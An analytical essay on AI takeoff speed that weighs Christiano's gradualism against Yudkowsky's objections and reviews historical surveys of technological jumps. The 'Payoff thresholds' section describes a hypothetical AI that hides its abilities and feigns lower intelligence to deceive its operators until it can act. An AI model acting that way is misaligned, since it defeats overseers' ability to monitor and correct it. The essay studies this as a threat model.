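The quantity that Christiano expected to be continuous was usefulness, meaning roughly what an AI system is worth to the people who use it. He expected a powerful AI to have precursors, weaker systems that come before it and do some of what it does. A precursor that does nothing useful, like the first reactor an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, gives the world no head start. His argument therefore has to show that the precursors would matter, and it goes like this:

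1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will speed up economic growth almost as much and give its owners almost as much military power.
3. So AI will transform the world before the incredibly capable AI exists.

The slightly worse AI has a slightly worse precursor of its own, and so on back to products that hardly matter. Repeating the argument extends it from two neighboring systems to the whole takeoff, but one wide gap in the series is enough to produce a jump. The argument also doesn't specify how much time separates each system from the next, which could be a year or a day.

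### Why developers would fill the gaps

Christiano's conclusion depends mostly on his view that developers are trying to make AI useful. If a change would make a system far more valuable, they will look for it and make it as early as they can, even if the result is slow or expensive. With many people searching for profitable improvements, there should be few large ones left to arrive all at once in the final system.

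Christiano also put this in terms of money. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending $5 billion on an AI that would merely transform the world, in return for six months of absurd profits. A rival could likewise have spent less, earlier, on a smaller military advantage and used it to seize the company's assets.

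In 2021, he separated two beliefs behind this: that valuable things usually take a lot of work, and that larger rewards attract more people to do the work. He was somewhat surer of the first, which he considered a strong regularity in the history of technology. Either belief alone makes a huge leap from little work unlikely.

Yudkowsky objected that the economic argument assumes developers can control their most capable systems. If they can't, a sensible company might keep a powerful system in the laboratory and give up the profits, so outsiders would see no transformation. He also expected regulation to keep many useful systems off the market. These objections limit the argument but don't refute it. Competition still gives developers a strong reason to improve whatever customers will pay for, though a much weaker one to improve or reveal abilities that nobody is buying.

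Christiano estimated the time between systems from the speed of earlier progress. He asked how long AI would take to become twice as useful after matching people's output in some field. He guessed about a year rather than weeks, because AI should improve at about the same rate then as it did shortly before. This supplies the time estimate that the three steps leave out, but only if the rate of improvement does not suddenly change.

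### Ninety-five percent of the technology

In 2021 Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay section by section. He called the inference that a slightly worse AI would have almost the same effect "massively invalid". He argued that a system might contain 19 of the 20 insights behind its successor without having 95 percent of its ability, and that effects do not grow in proportion to ability. He could think of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not airplanes that flew 80 percent slower than the Flyer, and experiments with nuclear systems before the first working reactor did not produce much power.

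Christiano answered that whatever a world-ending prototype did, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, perhaps more slowly. His claim was about what the systems could do, and he had no strong view about how much technology they would share. If the prototype could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system from years before could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to take off.

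Yudkowsky's examples therefore refute a claim that Christiano's argument did not need. Two machines can share nearly all their parts and still differ enormously in what they do, because a single missing part can make that difference. But the examples do show abilities appearing suddenly. In a LessWrong *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a participant reproduced a table that lists aviation as a plausible case of a big discontinuity and credits it to the Wright brothers, described there as more analytical and capable than anyone before them.

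Most of the examples did not have a large effect straight away. The Flyer did not transform travel in 1903. Bitcoin was still small and hard to use in 2010, according to Astral Codex Ten, and became a big business over the following decade. The useful precursor of a successful cryptocurrency was an earlier, less popular version of the same one. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the 2021 discussions, argued on Christiano's behalf that things do happen for the first time, but in poor prototypes, and that the large effects follow much later, after heavy investment. She said he would expect a smooth trend in the cost of travel per mile, which many people were trying to reduce, but not in the height that machines could fly, which hardly anyone was working on. In her version of Christiano's view, AI had already had its equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight, perhaps with AlexNet,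 an image-recognition network from 2012.

Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because the Flyer flew and earlier machines did not, and nobody could have predicted the date of the first flight by studying the travel industry. Rob Bensinger added that how well a first version works depends on the physics of the technology. The first airplane carried one person a short distance, but the first atomic bombs destroyed cities. Bensinger was right that no general law makes first versions harmless. Still, the Flyer and Bitcoin are poor evidence for a sudden transformation of the world, and Christiano had already accepted nuclear weapons as the main exception to his rule.

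### A single missing insight

One reply is that AGI may require one idea that nobody has had yet, and that AI without it can do comparatively little. Christiano called such an idea "secret sauce". He thought history contained few examples and that AI applications so far had depended only a little on key insights.

Yudkowsky replied with a list that included fission weapons, AlphaGo, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and the Wright brothers' use of a wind tunnel. He also named AlphaFold 2, which combined many techniques with precedents elsewhere. He thought only DeepMind knew how to put them together. If so, a team can gain a large lead without any single new idea, which makes the objection broader than Christiano's name for it suggests.

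Christiano granted that individual AI projects improve suddenly all the time. A network that has learned nothing may start working once someone tells its builders about a better training method. He did not expect this at the leading edge, where teams have already made the easy improvements. Asked about algorithms that suddenly solve a problem much faster, he guessed that big jumps account for about 10 percent of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. By that estimate, if programs for some task become a thousand times faster, big jumps contribute a factor of about two and steady improvement contributes a factor of about five hundred. He admitted that he did not know the subject deeply.

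Insights that took few resources to find have sometimes mattered a great deal outside computing. A participant in the *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* listed several "cheap physics hacks", including the Bessemer process for making steel and the Bayer and Hall–Héroult processes for making aluminum. Christiano's rule allows for exceptions like these, so individual examples matter less than how often such cases occur.

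Yudkowsky doubted that heavy investment would uncover the crucial idea early. He used the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for something that can be known but is not yet widely known. He said that if Christiano was right, there could be no such secret on the way to AGI, and nobody could be in a position to spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought the history of technology was full of such secrets. Christiano replied that the more people have searched an area, the more work it usually takes to do much better there.

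In another discussion, critics compared existing AI methods with horses. Breeders kept making horses faster, but cars improved more quickly and replaced them. Christiano agreed that new methods often overtake old ones, but said the new method usually starts out worse, so people see many bad cars before a good one. A critic answered that the bad cars had received little attention, and that someone who had invested in horses would still have been surprised. The two were describing different things, because transport as a whole may improve smoothly while one way of providing it collapses, and a forecaster who watches only the leading method will miss the change.

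The same critic argued that a few inventions have most of the impact, so their rarity is little comfort. Carl Shulman, by contrast, thought the rarity mattered a lot. He already expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI was improving AI, and he thought a huge, unprecedented leap in algorithms at exactly that moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

Bensinger didn't see why the record of other technologies should count for much, because general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in humans. He wrote that someone who has walked into a bookstore should stop worrying that most stores do not sell books. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, started from a probability of about 5 percent that AI would make such a jump, assuming that one technology in twenty does. He would have raised it if AI depended on something wholly new, as nuclear weapons depended on new physics,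 but he did not see why a human brain should be a different kind of thing from a neural network.

Shah and Bensinger had identified that the objection depends on whether existing methods can lead to AGI through scaling and refinement. If they can, the missing insight explains little, but if general intelligence needs something these methods lack, the money already spent on them gives much less protection against a surprise. The objection remains plausible as a claim that existing methods lack something essential, though each new ability they acquire makes that claim less likely to be right.

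### A threshold of generality

Christiano next considered a threshold beyond which an AI can keep learning until it masters anything. He thought the first general AI would be weaker than a human in other ways, because developers choose what to give up. If generality is very valuable, they will accept a slow or costly system to get it early. He therefore rejected the picture of early AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks each year until it reaches zero, when the AI crosses the threshold and takes off.

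Yudkowsky found this very plausible but did not think it supported Christiano's conclusion. Once the first general system produced an exciting result, its developers might give it a hundred times as much computing power. Even if it were a poor general reasoner, it might also have abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing software, doing exact arithmetic, accessing its own code, and playing superhuman Go after one day of practice.

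Christiano's forecast therefore requires AI to remain for years in a middle range, where it is general enough to transform the economy but not yet general enough to cause a runaway takeoff. His point about developers' choices makes this middle range likely but does not show how long it would last.

Scott Alexander illustrated the difficulty in Astral Codex Ten with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes everything. The rate of progress is the same in both years, and anyone who knew the right measure could have extrapolated it. The precursor exists, but only a year earlier and with far less influence. The generality objection is therefore a strong argument about the length of the takeoff, but a much weaker reason to expect a break in the trend.

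### Understanding that arrives all at once

Christiano also discussed the argument that understanding might "click", meaning that an AI might go quickly from understanding very little to understanding nearly everything because facts about the world are connected. He wrote that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether it had any merit.

Yudkowsky said he had a different argument in mind. He meant that one set of mental abilities, which evolution had selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, also worked for building spaceships. He added that many abilities seemed to have emerged together between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

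A participant in a 2019 LessWrong discussion tried to explain what might cause a sudden jump in capability. He imagined giving copies of himself a thousand years to study the whole internet. He doubted that copies aged 12 would produce much of value, but thought that copies aged 19 might produce a great deal. Somewhere between those ages, he suggested, a learner may become good enough at telling useful information from rubbish to plan its own education, and small advantages then compound. He called this highly speculative and allowed that the change might be gradual.

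The thought experiment explains how a small difference in learning ability could become a very large difference in knowledge, but not why developers would see no benefit until the last step. An assistant that picks slightly better sources gives slightly better answers, so companies have a reason to improve this skill from the beginning. Nobody in these exchanges gave evidence of a sharp threshold in learning, so this is the weakest of the objections unless it is another way of describing a threshold of generality.

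### Chimpanzees and humans

The human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the two species separated a few million years ago, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the number of neurons grew by a similar factor between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees without any comparable result. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes could have made them much better at these things. Alexander compares this to a company that forgets to have a sales department and sees sales leap from almost nothing to millions when it opens one. AI developers would not make such an obvious omission, since they are trying to make useful products. AI Impacts gave much the same reply and added that humans may owe their success more to language and shared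 knowledge than to superior individual minds.

Yudkowsky accepted that AI developers aim at generality in a way that evolution did not. But he argued that evolution works by adding a modest number of genes, so the step from apes to humans shows that a small change to a brain can produce a huge range of new abilities. Such changes exist whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI researchers may come across one before narrower systems have time to transform the economy. Christiano could use the same fact to argue that if the change is simple and valuable, people looking for it should find it early, while AI is still weak in other respects.

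Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted both halves of Christiano's reply. He gave about even odds that other animals could easily have evolved culture, and only 30 percent that AI developers would reliably avoid oversights like evolution's. Culture may be of little use until a species can copy skills accurately. Raising the chance of a correct copy from 90 to 95 percent, for instance, doubles the number of times a skill is likely to pass from one animal to the next. Researchers also have oversights, and Ngo pointed to the years when the field dismissed neural networks. Shah answered that evolution had not been selecting for culture at all, whereas developers do select for intelligence. The comparison with evolution shows that a small design change can have enormous consequences, but it is weak evidence about whether AI developers would find that change suddenly or late. Alexander also thought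 it should not carry much weight.

### Payoff thresholds

Steady technical progress can have sudden consequences. Boats may improve a little every year until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts gave the example of a gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 meters per second than at just under. In the example, existing guns fire bullets at only 100 meters per second. Buyers would pay a hundred times as much for the better gun, so manufacturers would make it even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce.

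Suppose an ordinary gun fires bullets at 100 meters per second, is worth $1,000 to its buyer and costs $990, while a new gun fires them at 500 meters per second, is worth $100,000 and first sells for $99,000. Bullet speed has jumped, but buyers get about the same value per dollar as before. The price can then fall gradually. Grace concluded that the things people care about directly, such as economic value, should change more continuously than technical measures, because people spend more where they expect a larger reward. She called this a theoretical argument and did not know how well the evidence supported it. Nuclear weapons fit it to some extent, since their explosive power per unit of mass jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump.

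This answer works well for an ordinary market, but it relies on manufacturers knowing roughly where the threshold is, and AI developers often can't tell in advance which improvement will make a system suddenly valuable. Power can also jump even when value for money rises smoothly. An army that can afford the $99,000 gun will still outshoot one that can't, so a government worried about one actor dominating the rest may care more about the bullet's speed than the gun's price.

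Yudkowsky's own thresholds concerned an AI's ability to deceive its operators. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has a strong reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it if it didn't, but it can act once it is certain of hiding everything. Its ability may have risen only slightly in between, perhaps over two hours, but its behavior changes completely. Alexander gives a similar example in Astral Codex Ten, in which an AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and expects to need an IQ of 800 to build the necessary weapon. Its best plan is to wait a year while pretending to be less intelligent than it is. People would see slower progress than expected, followed by a catastrophe.

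This objection holds up best, and Christiano's premise about usefulness does little to answer it. Companies compete to make AI better at work that customers want, and no customer is paying for an AI that can deceive its owner perfectly. Companies therefore have no commercial reason to fill the gap with useful, partly successful versions. The scenario does assume an AI with hidden aims and the judgment to wait, and the argument about thresholds does not establish that assumption. But if such an AI existed, continuous progress in its abilities would not guarantee that its behavior changed gradually.

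### Grace's eleven reasons for a jump

In 2018, AI Impacts considered eleven possible reasons for a jump, including payoff thresholds. The table summarizes each reason and what would have made it more persuasive to Grace.

| Possible reason for a jump | Reply | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans far outdid other apes | Evolution was not selecting for what humans do well | Humans far outdo apes at something evolution did select for |
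| Bigger brains bring outsized gains | Developers would already be using a lot of hardware | Firm links between brain size and important skills |
| Intelligence explosion | Feedback loops rarely dominate the world | Reasons to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop |
| One simple algorithm | Many inventions are simple, yet jumps are rare | Intelligence is unusually simple, and simple inventions do cause jumps |
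| AI is easy to copy | Copies replace slightly worse software | Another large jump that comes first |
| Finding a design takes more computing power than running it | The new design still replaces slightly worse software | A stronger version of the argument |
| A new kind of technology may start at a high level | Older, broader measures would jump too | Important technologies that started high in the past |
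| AlphaZero may have been a jump | One case says little about AGI | A confirmed jump on a measure people had tried to improve |
| Uneven skills | Machines can help people before replacing them | A pattern of such jumps elsewhere |
| Payoff thresholds | People spend more where the reward is larger | Frequent jumps in value, and a reason AGI is prone to them |
| Overtaking humans | People and tasks vary widely | A very narrow range of human ability |

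The argument that AGI could start high relies on the first of anything being a leap from zero. The first airplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had built a series of flying machines that grew to that size from the width of an atom. Grace replied that few people care about the width of airplanes. She argued that if AGI started high on something important, an older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump too. She knew of no counterexample but admitted that the search for past jumps might have missed some.

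Uneven skills are a more practical concern. A self-driving car must be safe in every respect before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore improve suddenly when such cars become common. Often people can use the machine's strengths earlier, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But, as AI Impacts acknowledged, a human driver can't use the very quick reactions of a computer that steers badly. The same problem could arise with an AI scientist that lacked only one skill it needed to work alone.

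Christiano also addressed the worry that eleven reasons could add up to a strong case even if each is doubtful. He held that every consideration he had discussed was compatible with steady acceleration, so combining them did not strengthen the case for a jump. The entries in the table also overlap. Easy copying magnifies a jump only if something else has caused one, and extra hardware brings a sudden gain only if the chance to use it appears suddenly, perhaps with a new algorithm. The case for a jump depends mostly on the simple algorithm, the intelligence explosion and the payoff thresholds.

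### What each side counted as evidence

The two sides disagreed about which facts were relevant. Yudkowsky did not think the lengths of bridges or the sizes of ships had anything to do with how intelligence scales. He wanted to reason from human evolution and how thinking systems work. Cotra replied that the study of bridges assumed only one similarity between bridges and AI, that people were trying hard to improve both. Christiano's premise requires exactly that similarity. The comparison offers some evidence about how often determined effort produces a leap, but very little about what general intelligence could do once it existed.

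Christiano offered to make predictions about revenue, jobs or performance on any benchmark. He said he would be surprised if research regularly produced something worth far more than the money spent on it. In the discussion of his 2018 essay, he also said that even one new algorithm with a sudden, large speed-up and significant economic impact would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that measures such as revenue and benchmark performance could stay smooth until shortly before the end of the world. According to Astral Codex Ten, he called it "a shell game" to point to smooth trend lines and then expect smooth changes in the abilities people care about. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was free to name a better measure.

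This made the two views hard to test. Christiano predicted that people would start using weak coding assistants, which would then slowly improve. Yudkowsky's view also permits this, so seeing it happen could not be strong evidence for either view.

They eventually found a question on which they differed, which was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, by the end of 2025. In their first exchange about it, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more, and Christiano put it below 4 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast of how fast AI would improve at mathematics. But a DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, so the gold-medal systems had a slightly weaker precursor, as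 Christiano's argument implies they would.

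## How often technologies jump: the survey of historical discontinuities

Several of Grace's replies to the eleven arguments depend on how often technologies in general have jumped. In 2018 AI Impacts called that rate "extremely low", but it had verified only about five jumps and had not finished looking. Grace and her colleagues had found many more by April 2020, when they published fuller results.

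### How the researchers chose their cases

The project started with explosives. Grace (2015) wrote that the weight of explosive needed to blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could have blown up more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. She described such leaps as historical exceptions and began a list of them. Discover reported that AI Impacts then offered rewards of $50 to $500 for further examples. AI Impacts also asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs.

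This produced about ninety suggestions. For each one they took up, the researchers looked for something they could measure over a long period. For cotton gins, for example, they might measure how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, or the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they favored measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. They left out measures that nobody tries to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They had examined around fifty of the suggestions only partly or not at all.

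AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. The team last substantially revised the web page in 2020.

### Turning a jump into years

For each new record in a trend, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been improving until then. They treated the earlier progress as either a straight line or an exponential curve, depending on which looked right, and leaned towards the exponential if they were unsure. Then they worked out how many years of progress at the old rate the new record represented, and subtracted the years that had really passed. For a straight line, the formula is:

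size of jump in years = (new value − old value) ÷ yearly gain − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a measure rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years of progress. For an exponential curve, the calculation uses logarithms. If the measure had been growing by a third of a percent a year, which is also two units a year at 600, it would have needed about 86 years to reach 800, and the jump would be worth about 81 years.

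Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once does not count as having jumped. The formula also makes large jumps much easier in slow fields than in fast ones. In the example, a gain of one-third equals almost a century of progress. If a measure doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did for decades, a hundred-year jump would require about a quadrillionfold gain, and a thirtyfold gain overnight would equal only about ten years of progress. The formula should therefore register few large jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI, even if some advances have sudden and serious effects.

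AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth at least 100. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that the new record clearly broke with a well-established trend. It needed this last test for cases like Christopher Columbus's second voyage across the Atlantic, which was much faster than his first. The formula counts the difference as a jump of 1,465 years, but AI Impacts suggested more ordinary explanations, such as chance variation in crossing times, a more experienced crew, and Columbus's intention, on the second voyage, to sail to the place he reached.

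### The ten large jumps

The researchers found 88 jumps worth ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both large and robust. Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump of some kind, and twelve of them, or 32 percent, contained at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all fourteen of these jumps:

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
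|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German siege gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
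| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying people or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

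There are more jumps than events because one event can break several records. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, for three measures of height that coincided in ancient Egypt.

Some of the most famous inventions are missing from the table. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the figures for earlier gins are too unreliable to confirm this. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. The Paris Gun is on the list, although its shells were small and it could hit only targets as large as a city. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that fame and discontinuity seemed connected, but not closely. She expected further work to change many details, but said she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three events.

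### Nuclear weapons

Over about eleven centuries, the best chemical explosives went from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its strength. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Explosive strength had doubled fewer than two times over those centuries, and this single step added more than eleven doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress on an exponential trend, and at more than 3,000 years on the other trends the researchers tried.

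The cost of an explosion shows no such break. According to one anecdote, a bomb like Fat Man cost about $25 million to make, or $335 million in 2014 dollars. It exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, so it cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs the United States had built by 1946 raises this to about $111,000. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate for an equal explosion cost about $5,600. The first atomic bombs were therefore not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same force, and may have been more expensive.

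This comparison is rough because the prices for conventional explosives are 25 years too early and cover only the explosive material, whereas the nuclear figures cover whole bombs. The comparison also leaves out a large part of the bomb's military value. A single aircraft could carry Fat Man, which was as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT, more than any aircraft could carry. A government deciding how to defend its cities would have cared about that much more than about dollars per ton.

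Grace's view, which she had already suggested in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that the most valued measures change most smoothly. The nuclear case only partly supports this, because armed forces also wanted lighter bombs and had been looking for them.

People did not develop nuclear weapons earlier because they did not know such weapons were possible. A few years before 1945, even physicists generally thought they were impossible. As soon as the American government took the possibility seriously, it considered the project worth an enormous investment. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that the weapons were already worth building by the time people discovered them. Nuclear weapons are an exception to Christiano's rule because people could not invest in them before noticing the opportunity.

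### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

For about eighty years, passenger liners crossed the Atlantic a little faster every few years. Then, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, around four times the liners' record. At the old rate of progress, ships would have needed another 351 years to reach that speed.

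Airplanes themselves had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for a liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, so for sixteen years airplanes became faster without affecting the transatlantic record. Once an airplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, the record jumped in a single day to reflect all those years of improvement.

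Grace found the same pattern in the first intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile flies without power for most of its journey, so it can travel far only if it starts out very fast. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing would require about 7,000 knots. Any missile that could cross the ocean was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, unless airplanes had become nearly as fast by then.

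In both cases, the jump would have astonished someone who watched only the record, but could have been foreseen by following the progress of airplanes or rockets. An AI scientist that lacked only one necessary skill could surprise people in the same way. The flight is less worrying as a precedent for sudden effects, because Alcock and Brown were competing for a newspaper's cash prize and liners went on carrying most passengers for decades.

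### The SS Great Eastern

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's Great Eastern, designed to carry passengers from Britain to the Far East, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship when it was launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because the researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships. The substitution was reasonable, since the world's largest ship three years earlier had been only slightly bigger than the navy's. If earlier growth was exponential, the paper gives a jump equal to 416 years of progress at the previous rate by an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years by weight.

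However, the warships fit a hyperbola better. The researchers found that 1/T³, where T is a ship's capacity in tons, fell over time in nearly a straight line that would reach zero in about 1869. T grows without limit as 1/T³ approaches zero, so the curve predicts ships of unlimited size by about 1869. Measured against this curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 years early by capacity and 13 by weight.

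These smaller figures do not show that the ship was nearly on schedule, because a curve that predicts infinitely large ships in 1869 cannot make any ship of 1858 more than 11 years early, whatever its size. Shipbuilders did not follow the curve, and built nothing longer than the Great Eastern until 1899. The forecaster Nuño Sempere used this 41-year delay as the size of the jump in his own earlier investigation, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The ship was therefore 11, 41 or 416 years ahead of its time, depending on the measure.

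The choice of curve matters for AI takeoff because Christiano expects the world economy to grow hyperbolically. Near the date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite, almost any leap can look like a continuation of the trend. Knowing that progress was continuous with a hyperbolic trend would therefore do very little to help a government judge how much warning it would have had.

The Great Eastern also shows that a large jump can come from building something for which there is little demand. There was never enough traffic to the Far East to fill the ship, so its owners put it on the Atlantic route, where they expected $700,000 from the first American venture and took in $120,000. They sold it in 1864 after years of losses, and it later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. Christiano's argument concerns improvements that would be profitable, so a ship that lost money is weak evidence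 against it.

### The measures most likely to jump

AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, so 32 percent is too high for technologies in general. The team called its figures a loose upper bound. The bound isn't strict because the researchers looked at only a short period for some trends and may have missed jumps outside it.

The jumps were also concentrated in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the length of a bridge or the size of a ship, which is desirable but is not the product's whole purpose. These 16 trends contained 73 of the 88 jumps, an average of 4.6 each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Only three trends tracked something close to overall value, such as the real price of books, and the researchers found no jumps in them. This fits Grace's view that value should change more smoothly than technical features, but these three trends were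 also especially hard to measure, so jumps in them would have been easy to miss.

Progress in transatlantic travel was gradual while shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband and more uneven in the age of flight, when AI Impacts thought people were paying less attention to the crossing record. This also suggests that neglected measures may jump more often, in which case a list made up largely of them will exaggerate how often important measures jump.

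Sempere's study of journeys around the world shows how much the choice of curve matters. Yuri Gagarin went around the Earth in 108 minutes in 1961, far faster than any airplane. If progress is measured in hours saved, he was only one year ahead of the trend, because airplanes had already left few hours to save. If each halving of the time counts as equal progress, he was 27.5 years ahead.

### When a jump is really a change of pace

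Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After YBCO, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. After the British jet Fairey Delta 2 set the airspeed record in 1956, the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. Grace suggested that someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress afterwards, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking.

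The link comes partly from the method. When progress speeds up, the researchers start a new trend only at the third fast record. Suppose a measure has been rising by one unit a year and then begins to rise by a steady 30 units a year. The first record at the new pace adds 30 years of progress at the old pace in one year, so it counts as a 29-year jump, although the measure has only started rising faster. Some of the 88 jumps are probably of this kind.

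Progress in a field can also speed up sharply without producing a jump by AI Impacts' main calculation. When jet-powered cars arrived, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising by 164, about ninety times as fast. Yet none of these cars was even ten years ahead of the average rate of progress since the first record.

The survey's most important limit for the argument about takeoff is that progress can become extremely fast without a jump, as it does in both Hanson's growth modes and Christiano's hyperbolic growth. Evidence that jumps are uncommon counts against Yudkowsky's picture of one system suddenly leaving the rest behind, but not against a transition that takes only a few years. The survey gives some support to fast transitions, since about two-fifths of its trends changed pace sharply at some point.

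### Sempere's fifty technologies

To avoid choosing cases that were likely to show jumps, Sempere later took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. The list ranges from aviation and nuclear power to condoms, candles and roller coasters. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated twelve of the actual or possible discontinuities as big, which is 24 percent of the fifty technologies. The full table appears in the discussion of the *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*.

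This sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but the judgments are much looser. Sempere did not fit trends or calculate years, and readers disputed several of his entries. He listed the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips, as a possible big discontinuity, but Rohin Shah pointed out that it was at first slower and less reliable than the older type. Another reader added that the amount of computing a dollar could buy rose at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Sempere also suggested that printing took off in Europe because Gutenberg applied Chinese methods to a simpler alphabet. A critic replied that European printers had almost certainly developed their methods independently, and Sempere marked his explanation as probably wrong.

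AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the fifty technologies, which allows a rough check on Sempere's judgment. He had rated seven of the eight as plausibly having a big discontinuity, while AI Impacts had found jumps in only three, all of them large and robust. Sempere guessed that about a third of his twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be four of the fifty technologies, or 8 percent.

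### Whether the base rate is still "extremely low"

The jumps AI Impacts had documented by 2018 included nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster airplanes. The finished survey, which used the same threshold of about ten years, listed fifteen events that caused robust jumps, ten of them large, and another 48 that caused doubtful ones. Grace concluded that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but her team later came across many where they had not been looking.

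How common they are depends on the question:

| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| How many of the 38 chosen trends had a large, robust jump? | 32% |
| How many of Sempere's 50 technologies had a big discontinuity? | 24%, or about 8% by a stricter test |
| How much of the progress in an average chosen trend came from large, robust jumps? | 14% |
| How likely was a large, robust jump in a given trend in a given year? | 0.1% |

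The phrase "extremely low" fits only the last row. At that rate, someone who followed a hundred unrelated trends for ten years would expect to see one large, robust jump. Even that rate depends heavily on how many early, poorly recorded centuries one includes.

A reader of Sempere's table objected that his rate covers a technology's whole history, whereas the debate is about the point at which AI becomes AGI. The reader argued that a jump at exactly that point should be much less likely. Shah also thought 24 percent reasonable for a whole field but gave a far lower estimate for AGI.

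The objection to Sempere's 24 percent is right, but the yearly rate understates the chance that a particular level of ability will fall inside a jump, because a large jump passes many levels at once. Carl Shulman made this point about AI milestones in a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, though he still thought that most milestones would not fall inside a jump. The best starting figure for the chance that AI will reach human level by a jump is therefore the share of progress that came from jumps. This was 14 percent, or 16 percent on a logarithmic scale, and it is probably too high for technologies in general because of how AI Impacts chose its trends. Christiano guessed a slightly lower figure, about 10 percent, for the share of progress in algorithms that comes from big jumps.

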